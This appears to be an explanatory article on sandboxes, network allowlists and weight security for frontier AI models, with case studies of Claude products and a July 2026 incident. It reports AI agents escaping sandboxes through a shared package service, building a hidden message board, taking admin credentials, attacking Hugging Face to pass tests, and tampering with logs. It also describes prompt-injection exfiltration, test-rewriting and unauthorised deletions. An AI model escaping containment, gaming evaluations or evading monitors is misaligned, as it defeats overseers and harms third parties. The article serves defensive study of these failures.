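# Sandboxes, restricted internet access and control of model weights as safeguards for frontier AI models

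## What sandboxes, network limits and weight security are meant to prevent

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, typically a large language model that can hold a conversation and write and run code. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use two broad kinds of safeguard. Boundary safeguards are controls outside the model that limit what it can reach or who can have a copy of it. They include isolated computing environments, rules on network traffic and encryption of the files that contain the model. Conduct safeguards act on the model's behaviour. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests and give it standing instructions, known as a system prompt. They run classifiers, which are separate models that check requests, outputs or actions and flag or block those that look dangerous. They may also use software to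 check the model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct (chain-of-thought monitoring), or ask a person to approve a step before it happens.

The distinction matters because a language model's output is probabilistic. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that training, prompts and classifiers shape what a model tends to do, whereas limits on its environment determine what it can do. Anthropic also reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, in which attackers try to redirect a model by hiding instructions in material it reads. They succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they had 100 attempts and could adapt. A network rule that forbids a destination gives the same result on the hundredth attempt as on the first, provided that the rule forbids the right things and the software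 enforcing it has no exploitable flaw, which are both big assumptions.

Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the blast radius, which is the most damage the agent could do with the access it has. Better training lowers the likelihood of a failure, but every new permission increases the blast radius, however well the model behaves. Only a boundary on what the agent can access caps that damage.

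Other bodies classify safeguards slightly differently. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists monitoring, alignment and security measures, of which only the last are boundary safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between behavioural alignment, detection and intervention, and access control. It puts both human approval and sandboxing under access control, but approval has more in common with the conduct safeguards because it depends on somebody recognising a bad action. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data doesn't fit neatly among either the boundary or the conduct safeguards. It limits what the model can do, but does so by changing what the model knows, and the Forum notes that a user can restore the missing knowledge in a prompt or through further training.

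### The confinement problem

Computer scientists faced the problem of untrusted programs long before language models existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data back to the program's owner. Ordinary access controls cannot guarantee this, because the program needs the data to do its job. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak also generally leaves the customer with no sign that anything happened.

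Lampson started with total isolation, in which a confined program keeps no memory from one run to the next and calls no other program. He considered this sufficient but quite impractical, since nearly every program has to call on the operating system. So he let the confined program call software that the customer trusts, and required confinement of any untrusted program that it calls. Confinement then depends heavily on the trusted software, which Lampson acknowledged is hard to write. Data can escape through storage that another program later reads, through a legitimate output such as the bill for the service, or through a covert channel. A covert channel is one that was not designed to carry information, such as the program's effect on the machine's load. He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking a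 covert channel would take too many resources, he proposed limiting how much information could pass through it.

Lampson describes confinement as a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, rather than a property of the program itself, which is close to a definition of a boundary safeguard. He also required that a confined program retain no information between calls. Current agents don't meet that condition because they keep notes and project files between sessions. Anthropic warns that a hostile instruction planted in such a file will load again each time the agent starts.

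*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) applied the question to an AI more capable than people. It analysed various methods of controlling an "Oracle AI", a system that does nothing in the world except answer questions, and concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but would remain potentially dangerous. The risk remains because a person may act on the system's answers, which are legitimate outputs in Lampson's scheme, and blocking them would make the system useless.

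### From a proposed action to a real one

Developers have since built AI agents, which are models connected to software that carries out actions on their behalf. The model itself still produces only text. The surrounding software, often called a harness, sends it a task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request in an agreed format, for example to run a command or fetch a web page. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and prompts the model for the next step. This loop may run for hours.

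A proposed action therefore takes effect only when another program executes it, which leaves several places for a control. The harness can first send the request to a classifier or a person. The machine that runs the command can lack the files or permissions the command needs. A network gate can refuse the connection. Results can also be checked before the model reads them, which is where a defence against prompt injection would go. *Steerability via constraints* (2026), a paper on overseeing coding agents, describes a layer between the agent and the model where software can inspect or edit every prompt and response without changing the model.

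A check on a request has to detect harm from the request's wording, which may reveal little. For example, a command to run a project's tests executes whatever code the project contains. Limits on the machine, by contrast, apply to all of that code, whether or not anyone foresaw what it would do.

### Kinds of isolation

A sandbox is a computing environment isolated from the host machine and other systems. It usually runs the code and commands that a model produces, while the model itself runs on other hardware. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, especially whether they share its kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices.

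Containers are the weakest common type of sandbox. A container gives a program its own view of the file system and of running processes, but all containers on a machine share the same kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, notes that a kernel bug that affects one container therefore affects them all. The design in *Steerability via constraints* uses containers only for jobs that need a graphics processor, where a virtual machine would be too awkward, and full virtual machines for everything else.

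A stronger arrangement filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. The best-known tool for this, gVisor, places a substitute kernel, itself an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It intercepts each system call and controls what reaches the host. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of a healthcare deployment, reports that this added 20 to 40% overhead to sequential file reads. It also added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection, which hardly matters when the model needs 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Build tools that make unusual system calls can have higher overhead, according to *Sandlock* (2026), a paper proposing a lighter form of sandbox.

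A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on hardware simulated by software called a hypervisor, with support from the processor. An agent that takes complete control of the system inside the virtual machine must still get past the hypervisor. Virtual machines used to be slow to start, but Firecracker, a stripped-down version that *Tracekit Box* builds on, boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds. This is fast enough to give each job its own virtual machine.

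The strongest separation is an air gap, which usually means that a system has no connection to outside networks. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called the term underspecified. That criticism is fair, because a model that serves customers over the internet cannot be cut off from it, and staff need some way to manage even an isolated data centre. OpenAI preferred the term "flexible network isolation", in which sensitive workloads run offline, apart from untrusted networks, and the management network is treated with the same care. It acknowledged that internet-facing tools cannot work this way.

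This order ranks the barriers, but none of them is guaranteed to hold. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites incident reviews in which determined agents escaped from processes, containers and virtual machines, or bypassed the isolation through side and covert channels. Lampson had described covert channels more than fifty years earlier. Follow-up audits found that some agents had also disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. *Airlock* proposes a second virtual machine that handles all of the agent's network and storage traffic, so that the rules hold even if the agent completely controls its own machine. File-system performance and network delay for small messages worsened by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by half or more.

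These drawbacks help explain why isolation is less common than its advocates would like. *Sandlock* points out that setting up a container or small virtual machine is excessive for code that runs for 50 milliseconds. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, reports anecdotally that most users of such agents run no sandbox.

### Egress rules, allowlists and proxies

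A sandbox with an open internet connection protects little besides the host. An egress control is a rule on which outside destinations a workload may contact and what it may send there. The strict form blocks all destinations and services except those on an allowlist. The list is commonly enforced by a proxy, an intermediary program that all traffic must pass through. In *Steerability via constraints*, firewall rules reject any traffic from the agent that does not go to the proxy, so that the agent cannot bypass it.

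Most allowlists approve entire domains, so a site approved for downloading software may also accept uploads. After an attacker's instructions caused data to be sent out through an approved domain, Anthropic came to regard each allowlist entry as granting access to every function that anyone can reach through that domain. Finer rules could allow an agent to read a page but not post to it, or to use only part of a site. *Sandlock* found that none of the established isolation tools it compared supported such rules natively.

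Proxies can also keep passwords and access keys away from the agent. In *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine holds only placeholders for them. The proxy runs outside the virtual machine, inserts the real value when a request goes to an exact approved host, and strips it from any response. An agent under hostile influence can still misuse the service that a key opens, but it cannot leak the key because it never holds it.

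### Model weights

Sandboxes and network limits restrict what a running model can do, while weight security is meant to prevent theft of the model itself. Model weights are the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, stored in one or more files, and whoever holds them can run and alter it. A thief would escape most safeguards on the model's behavior at once, because the developer's classifiers and monitoring run on the developer's servers and would not come with the files. The stolen model would keep its refusal training, but the Frontier Model Forum reports that further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens of them, can rapidly undo it.

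Encryption works well for model weights stored as files, but a model needs the decrypted numbers to do its calculations. OpenAI wrote in a 2024 post that weights must be decrypted and deployed to be of any use, and that nearly all of their value comes from online use. The master keys that underpin web security can stay permanently disconnected from the internet, as can a store of cryptocurrency, but a commercial model has to run on machines that answer millions of requests.

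The practical aim is to keep decrypted weights in as small a part of the system as possible. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines one way to do this. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a small program called the loader, which runs in a separate virtual machine. The loader decrypts them and passes them to the processor that does the calculation. A key server releases the decryption key only after it receives cryptographic proof that the loader is running the approved code. The rest of the system can send requests to the loader but cannot read the weights. Anthropic presented this as early research and acknowledged that not all AI processors fully supported the necessary hardware protection, so it would still rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the hypervisor.

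### Four sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks of agents by cause. A user may direct the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness; deliberate harmful use by a person is called misuse. The model may take an unauthorised action, meaning one that nobody told it to take and that falls outside the scope its developer or user allowed. Or an outsider may steer the model, by prompt injection or by attacking the software around it. Theft of the model's weights is a fourth risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats weight theft separately from misuse of a deployed model. All twelve company policies it covered in December 2025 included measures against misuse, and eleven included weight security.

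| Source of harm | Sandbox | Egress control | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Keeps code run at the user's request away from the developer's systems and other customers' data | Stops a hosted agent from contacting targets off the list | Denies the user a private copy without safeguards |
| Model exceeding its scope | Limits the files, programs and credentials it can touch | Limits the outside systems it can affect | Stops it from copying its own weights elsewhere |
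| Outsider steering the model | Keeps private files out of reach of a hijacked agent | Blocks delivery of data to unlisted destinations | Matters only if the agent can reach the weights |
| Thief taking the weights | Stops a compromised workload from becoming a route to the servers that hold them | Blocks or slows the transfer of very large files | Keeps stored copies unreadable and limits who can obtain the key |

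These safeguards protect less against malicious users than the table row suggests. If someone asks for help with a weapon, the harmful product is the answer, which reaches them through the same channel every customer uses. A sandbox does not block that answer, so prevention depends on refusals, classifiers and decisions about who may have an account. A sandbox on the user's own computer protects that user from the agent, and a user with bad intentions can switch it off. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly describes sandboxing and permissions as especially relevant to misaligned or autonomous behaviour, where they limit the harm even if other safeguards fail.

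### A coding agent asked to fix a program

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a billing program fails its tests and fix the problem. The agent runs commands on her laptop. The model's weights stay on the AI company's servers, so this example doesn't involve weight security.

The agent might decide that an old folder elsewhere on the disk is causing the fault, and delete it. Nobody asked for this, so it is an unauthorised action. Training may make the deletion unlikely, and a developer asked to approve it might catch it if they read the request carefully. A sandbox that allows writing only inside the project folder blocks the deletion, whatever the agent's reasons.

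A project that a model is working on may include a text file from a stranger, with a hidden instruction to collect the laptop's cloud passwords and send them to an outside address. The model may well ignore the instruction. If it complies, the sandbox should stop the model from reading the password file, and the limits on outgoing connections should block the transfer. Both safeguards fail if the passwords are visible and the address belongs to an approved service on which the attacker has an account, because a list of permitted domains allows that connection. *Tracekit Box* keeps the real credentials outside the sandbox, so the model can't send them.

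The agent could also make the tests pass by rewriting them, leaving the billing error in place. No boundary stops this, because it happens inside the project folder and doesn't use the network. Monitoring the agent's reasoning might reveal the shortcut; otherwise the developer has to notice it when she reviews the changes. Isolation can at least ensure that she gets to review them. One design goal of *Sandlock* is to let software capture an agent's file changes, preview them, and then keep or discard them. In *Steerability via constraints*, the user fetches the agent's work by hand and decides on each branch separately.

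## How Anthropic contains Claude in its products

Anthropic has three main products in which Claude acts on a user's behalf, and it gave each a different boundary. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, a coding agent, works directly on a developer's computer. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, originally ran inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. In May 2026 Anthropic published an engineering account that explains these choices and describes several failures. According to the account, Anthropic by then routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

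### claude.ai: a container on Anthropic's servers

When a claude.ai user asks for a chart or a calculation, Claude may write code and run it in a gVisor container. The code can use the session's files, which disappear when the session ends, but it can't access anything on the user's computer. Anthropic enforces this limit on its own servers, so the user doesn't have to approve anything. The drawback is that Claude can do much less, because it has no lasting workspace and can't work on files where the user keeps them.

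The container mainly protects Anthropic's systems, and customers from one another, a familiar problem for companies that run other people's code. Skilled attackers had been testing gVisor long before AI agents existed, so Anthropic focused its security review on the newer software it had written around the container. This focus was sensible, because one of Anthropic's own network proxies later failed in Cowork.

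### Claude Code: approval fatigue and a sandbox

Claude Code can read and change files, run commands and use the network on the developer's own machine, because it would be of little use otherwise. At launch, Claude could read files freely but needed the developer's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic considered this workable for programmers, who can generally tell what a command will do.

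Within weeks, users were paying less attention to approval requests, a pattern Anthropic calls approval fatigue. They approved about 93% of the requests, though this doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%, but also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so people apparently still read carefully when the question seems worth it.

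Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced new features built on sandboxing. The sandbox lets commands read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks network access by default. The operating system (macOS or Linux) enforces these limits, rather than the user. Permission prompts fell by 84%.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs access to the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation.

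Anthropic's documentation treats the sandbox as a setting that users turn on. Without it, the project folder limits only Claude's file tools, and only through a permission prompt, so a command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. Even with the sandbox on, a separate process decides for each command whether to apply it. A tired user's approval or a persuasive injected instruction can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

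Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a malicious project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. In the simplest case, Claude Code loaded the project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project. Anthropic fixed all three by delaying such steps until the user accepts.

### Auto mode: a classifier in place of the user

Many users have switched off the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. As an alternative, Anthropic offers auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

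Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without the classifier's approval. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go through two stages of review. A quick first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or tool results. This prevents Claude's explanations from swaying the classifier towards a bad decision, and it keeps instructions hidden in tool results from reaching the classifier.

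Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, hence the claim that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions. That miss rate is uncertain because it rests on about nine misses out of 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

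In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic admitted that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Few people seem to review commands carefully. For a later study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with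 937 for auto mode alone.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users can choose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

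On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps on those plans. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What the rates mean over many sessions

A failure rate that seems small for one session can produce regular failures across a large company. The table shows how many failures to expect at the published rates.

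| What Anthropic measured | Reported rate | Expected number per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | About 93% | 930 approvals and 70 refusals |
| Overeager actions that auto mode catches | About 83% | 170 actions go ahead |
| Ordinary actions that auto mode wrongly blocks | 0.4% | 4 blocked actions |
| Prompt injections that succeed on one attempt | About 0.1% | 1 success |
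| Prompt injections that succeed within 100 adaptive attempts | 5–6% | 50 to 60 successful attacks |

If a company's developers run 1,000 sessions a day and Claude attempts an overeager action in one session out of 50 (an invented rate, for illustration), it would make 20 such attempts a day. If each attempt has an independent 17% chance of getting past auto mode's classifier, about three would get through each day, and the chance that at least one of any ten attempts gets through would be 84%.

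Prompt injection attackers can keep trying. If 1,000 sessions each include one hostile document, a success rate of 0.1% means one expected success and a 63% chance of at least one. Anthropic reports a success rate of 5–6% for 100 adaptive attempts, so an attacker who makes that many against each of 20 targets should expect to succeed against about one of them. If the attempts were independent and each had exactly a 0.1% chance, 100 of them would succeed in 9.5% of cases. Rounding may explain part of the gap. Another possible reason is that only a few situations are vulnerable, and repeating an attack on the others gains little.

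Later tests produced better results. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, designed attacks to find the classifier's weak points. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test prompt injection, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against any of three newer Claude models in auto mode. Even if all 720 attempts were independent, that result would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.4%. The attacks were also optimised against the older Opus 4.7, not the models tested, so the result isn't comparable with the figure for 100 adaptive attempts.

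### The employee who ran a stranger's prompt

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher ran an internal phishing test by emailing an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The request looked like ordinary collaboration, but among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic reports that Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

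Anthropic's defences against prompt injection are meant to detect actions that conflict with what the user wants. In this case the instructions came from the user, so there was no conflict to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. Developers also have legitimate reasons to let an agent use credentials, so training Claude to refuse every such request would make it less useful.

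Limits on file and network access would work here as they do in the billing example, because they don't depend on who gave the instruction. Anthropic concluded that no other defence would work. By default, Claude Code's sandbox blocks network access but lets commands read files outside the project. An employee who trusted the prompt might also approve an exception to the network block.

Anthropic has since added a rule to auto mode that forbids sending code or secrets to outside parties, even at the user's request. The rule might well have stopped this prompt, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action breaks it. In tests Anthropic ran before announcing the rule, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

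After the test, staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. Staff then added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Claude Cowork: a virtual machine

Many Cowork users can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic didn't want the boundary to depend on their approval. The first version ran Claude in a full virtual machine on the user's computer. Claude could reach only two folders on the computer, the one the user had selected and one containing Claude's own settings. Passwords stayed outside the virtual machine. The hypervisor enforced the main limit, and unlike in Claude Code, no outside process could grant an exception.

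A hijacked Claude could still damage everything in the selected folder. To reduce that risk, Cowork can share a folder as read-only, or let Claude edit files but not delete them.

The virtual machine takes time to start, and in the first version any failure to start made Cowork unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the harness out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside, so that Claude could at least help the user fix the fault. It also moved out the local connectors, which link Claude to other programs, partly because some had to work with databases on the computer. Anthropic judged that moving the harness made little difference to security, but the move did narrow what the hypervisor protects against. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that Claude's file tools and web fetches then ran directly on the computer, where the app's own permission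 checks limited them.

The May account describes the hypervisors in Anthropic's products as dependable. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* later reported that researchers at Accomplish AI had seen Claude use a software flaw to escape the virtual machine on a Mac, then read and write files far outside the connected folder.

### Data that left through an approved domain

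The incident that Anthropic calls its most consequential did not involve Claude escaping its sandbox. Cowork's network rules allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the allowlist.

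The sandbox worked as Anthropic had designed it. Claude read only the folder the user had shared and contacted only an approved address. But permission to contact Anthropic's service included permission to upload a user's files to a stranger's account. This case led Anthropic to treat each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that address. Before adding a domain, a company needs to ask what anyone with an account there can do, and assume that a hijacked agent could do all of it.

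The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) extends this to every permitted channel, including the connection to the model itself. Some model services can look up web pages on request, so an agent with no other network access might use that function to reach an outside site.

Anthropic fixed the Cowork flaw by adding a second proxy that allows requests to Anthropic's service only if they use the Cowork session's own temporary credential, so the attacker's key no longer works. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic can't distinguish Cowork requests from other customers' requests once they reach its servers. The fix covers one domain, and any other approved site with user accounts would need its own check.

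Checking the account doesn't always help either. CoSAI describes a consumer agent running on Claude that cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class. The agent had legitimate access to the booking system, which never checked whose reservation the agent was cancelling. A list of permitted domains could only have allowed or blocked the booking system as a whole.

### What isolation hides from security teams

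Large companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious activity. With Cowork, this software could detect that a virtual machine was running but couldn't monitor activity inside it, because the isolation that contained Claude also blocked the monitoring. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported similar criticism from Armadin, a security company, which noted that local virtual machines used to be a feature for developers and that putting them on nontechnical users' computers creates gaps in visibility.

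In May, Anthropic's approach to monitoring Cowork was to let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it acknowledged was not the same as live monitoring. At one stage, Cowork's activity didn't appear in audit logs or in the Compliance API, which companies use to collect records of how their staff use Claude. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, the Compliance API now captures Cowork sessions, and administrators can run their own endpoint detection and response (EDR) sensor inside the local virtual machine, though this feature is still in beta. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) announced another option, in which a company's own server inspects prompts and tool results and can block them before they reach Claude.

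CoSAI argues that a boundary should also raise an alarm when it blocks something, and that the records should be stored where the agent can't change them. Otherwise, blocking a connection protects the data, but nobody learns that an agent tried to send it.

### Cowork's move to the cloud

The largest change to Cowork since May is that it can now run on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Release notes* date the first of these cloud sessions to July 2026. New tasks on individual plans have run in the cloud since 6 October. Cloud sessions are on by default for Team customers and off by default for Enterprise customers, who can still run Cowork locally.

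Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a design much closer to the claude.ai container. Each session gets a temporary sandbox that can't reach the user's home or company network. A proxy outside the sandbox enforces the allowlist, so the allowlist should hold even if an agent takes over the sandbox. The credentials in the sandbox expire within hours, and credentials for connected services never enter it.

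Moving Cowork to the cloud has drawbacks for users. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* warns that working files disappear after the session unless Claude delivers them to the user, and that work with very large files may be slower. Claude can reach files on the user's computer only while the desktop app is open, and Anthropic's servers process any that it opens. A company's EDR sensor doesn't cover cloud sessions, so the visibility problem remains in a different form.

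The cloud sandbox doesn't contain everything Claude does. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that isolation limits where Claude's code runs, but not what Claude reads or does through the access a user has given it. A company's network rules don't apply to web search, web fetching or connectors. Even with network access turned off, Claude might read a hostile web page and send an email through a connector, unless an administrator has restricted those tools separately. Computer use, in which Claude operates the user's own screen, has no sandbox. Claude asks for permission before it uses each application, but it can use an approved application to change or delete files outside the folders the user connected.

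## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises to solve in an isolated environment. They broke into Hugging Face to get passing scores, though nobody had told them to attack a real company. OpenAI's technical report on the incident calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

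The incident involved two OpenAI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The prototype powered 95% of the agents involved, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

OpenAI's report is the main source for what happened inside its systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give a partly independent account of the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

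### The intended boundary

The exercises came from ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives a model software with a specified weakness and asks it to develop a working attack. Each run had its own container, where the agent could use a command line, write Python and install software. Network rules outside the container gave the ExploitGym agents no direct internet access.

The agents still needed software packages, which programmers usually download from public sites. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, inside its research network. Agents requested packages from Artifactory, which fetched them from outside the network. Some other research workloads could also read web pages through a central cache.

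For the evaluation, OpenAI deliberately turned off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. It wanted to measure the models' capabilities and therefore learn what safeguards they would need before release. A model that a classifier stops from writing attacks will score badly on ExploitGym however skilled it is. But the agents also ran without the system prompts and automatic review that its products use, so containment depended almost entirely on the boundary around the agents and on security staff noticing if it failed.

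### Transitive access through a shared service

A sandbox without an internet connection can still reach the internet through another machine that has one, which is called transitive access. The network rules allowed the agents to contact Artifactory, which had to contact outside servers to do its job. If an agent could get Artifactory to send a request the agent chose, that request would reach the internet.

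This resembles the Cowork flaw, in which an approved destination offered a function that Anthropic hadn't meant to approve. Here the extra functions came from software flaws, several of them previously unknown. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, noted that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

Artifactory also undermined the separation between agents. Each agent had its own container, but they all used the same package service, so anything one agent stored there could be visible to the others. Lampson described this kind of leak through shared storage.

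### Warnings from May to early July

The problem began during training on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch the files, but it left a file on the service. On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing protein database, left a note there asking others to upload the database. From the next day, more agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory gradually became a message board.

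Access control on the package service failed at this stage. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential that let them store files there, so they could leave notes without exploiting a flaw.

By 26 May, agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, so the egress control had failed as well. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload escaped through the web cache, which was supposed to provide controlled access to web content but let them write to an outside service. They found six Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and used them to create a repository and set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode was connected to the July attack.

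Around this time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. This should have been reported to the people responsible for security incidents, but in early July the leaders of incident response still did not know that the message board existed or how significant the agents' communication was.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used another flaw to turn the shared credential into administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory to leave messages for each other and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

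Monitoring worked on 27 June, but the human response failed. The responders already knew that the agents were attacking the network around the exercise, which was well outside the agents' task. This weakens one possible explanation for the failure, that signs of hacking are easy to dismiss when they come from a hacking test.

The agents continued until their heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that agents had taken control of the service. The responders shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials.

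OpenAI then rebuilt Artifactory. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the functions it knew to be vulnerable and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. There was still a complicated shared service between the agents and the internet, the arrangement that had made the earlier flaws dangerous.

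### The restart and the attack on Hugging Face

Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt Artifactory service came online, agents reached the internet again through a separate flaw in it. Later that day they set up a new message board. Wijk and colleagues explain that removing the old shared credential could not prevent this, because setting up the board needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages.

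Isolation from the host failed next, on 9 July, when two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked that attempt, but the agent reached the internet through Artifactory instead.

The agents also broke into a test application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open without a login, and used it as an outside base. Modal says its own platform and isolation were not compromised. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The agents could then act as real users, so Hugging Face's login checks were of little use.

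Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset designed to exploit Hugging Face's data-processing software. A production machine opened the dataset and returned confidential settings, including credentials. By that afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. The company's checks on uploaded data had failed, and the machines that processed strangers' files also held valuable secrets.

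Weak limits on what those secrets could open made the damage worse. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). By 13 July, they had run code on 41 production workers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions that Hugging Face reconstructed for each day. There were about 17,600 between 9 and 13 July, 7,677 of them on 11 July alone. That was a Saturday, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the attackers spread through its clusters over the weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

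### How the companies found out

Hugging Face used a language model to sort through security data and detected the intrusion from a combination of signals. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, when it still did not know which model was responsible.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that it could run on its own computers. The commercial models' refusals and classifiers had hindered Hugging Face, while the agents that attacked it had been running with theirs turned off. Hugging Face said this wasn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an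 incident. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that it recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside base they had used.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. They used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to take over a machine. In a separate run, agents found signing keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, which let them create new administrator credentials. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Software updates and the clean-up after the earlier compromise had both been inadequate.

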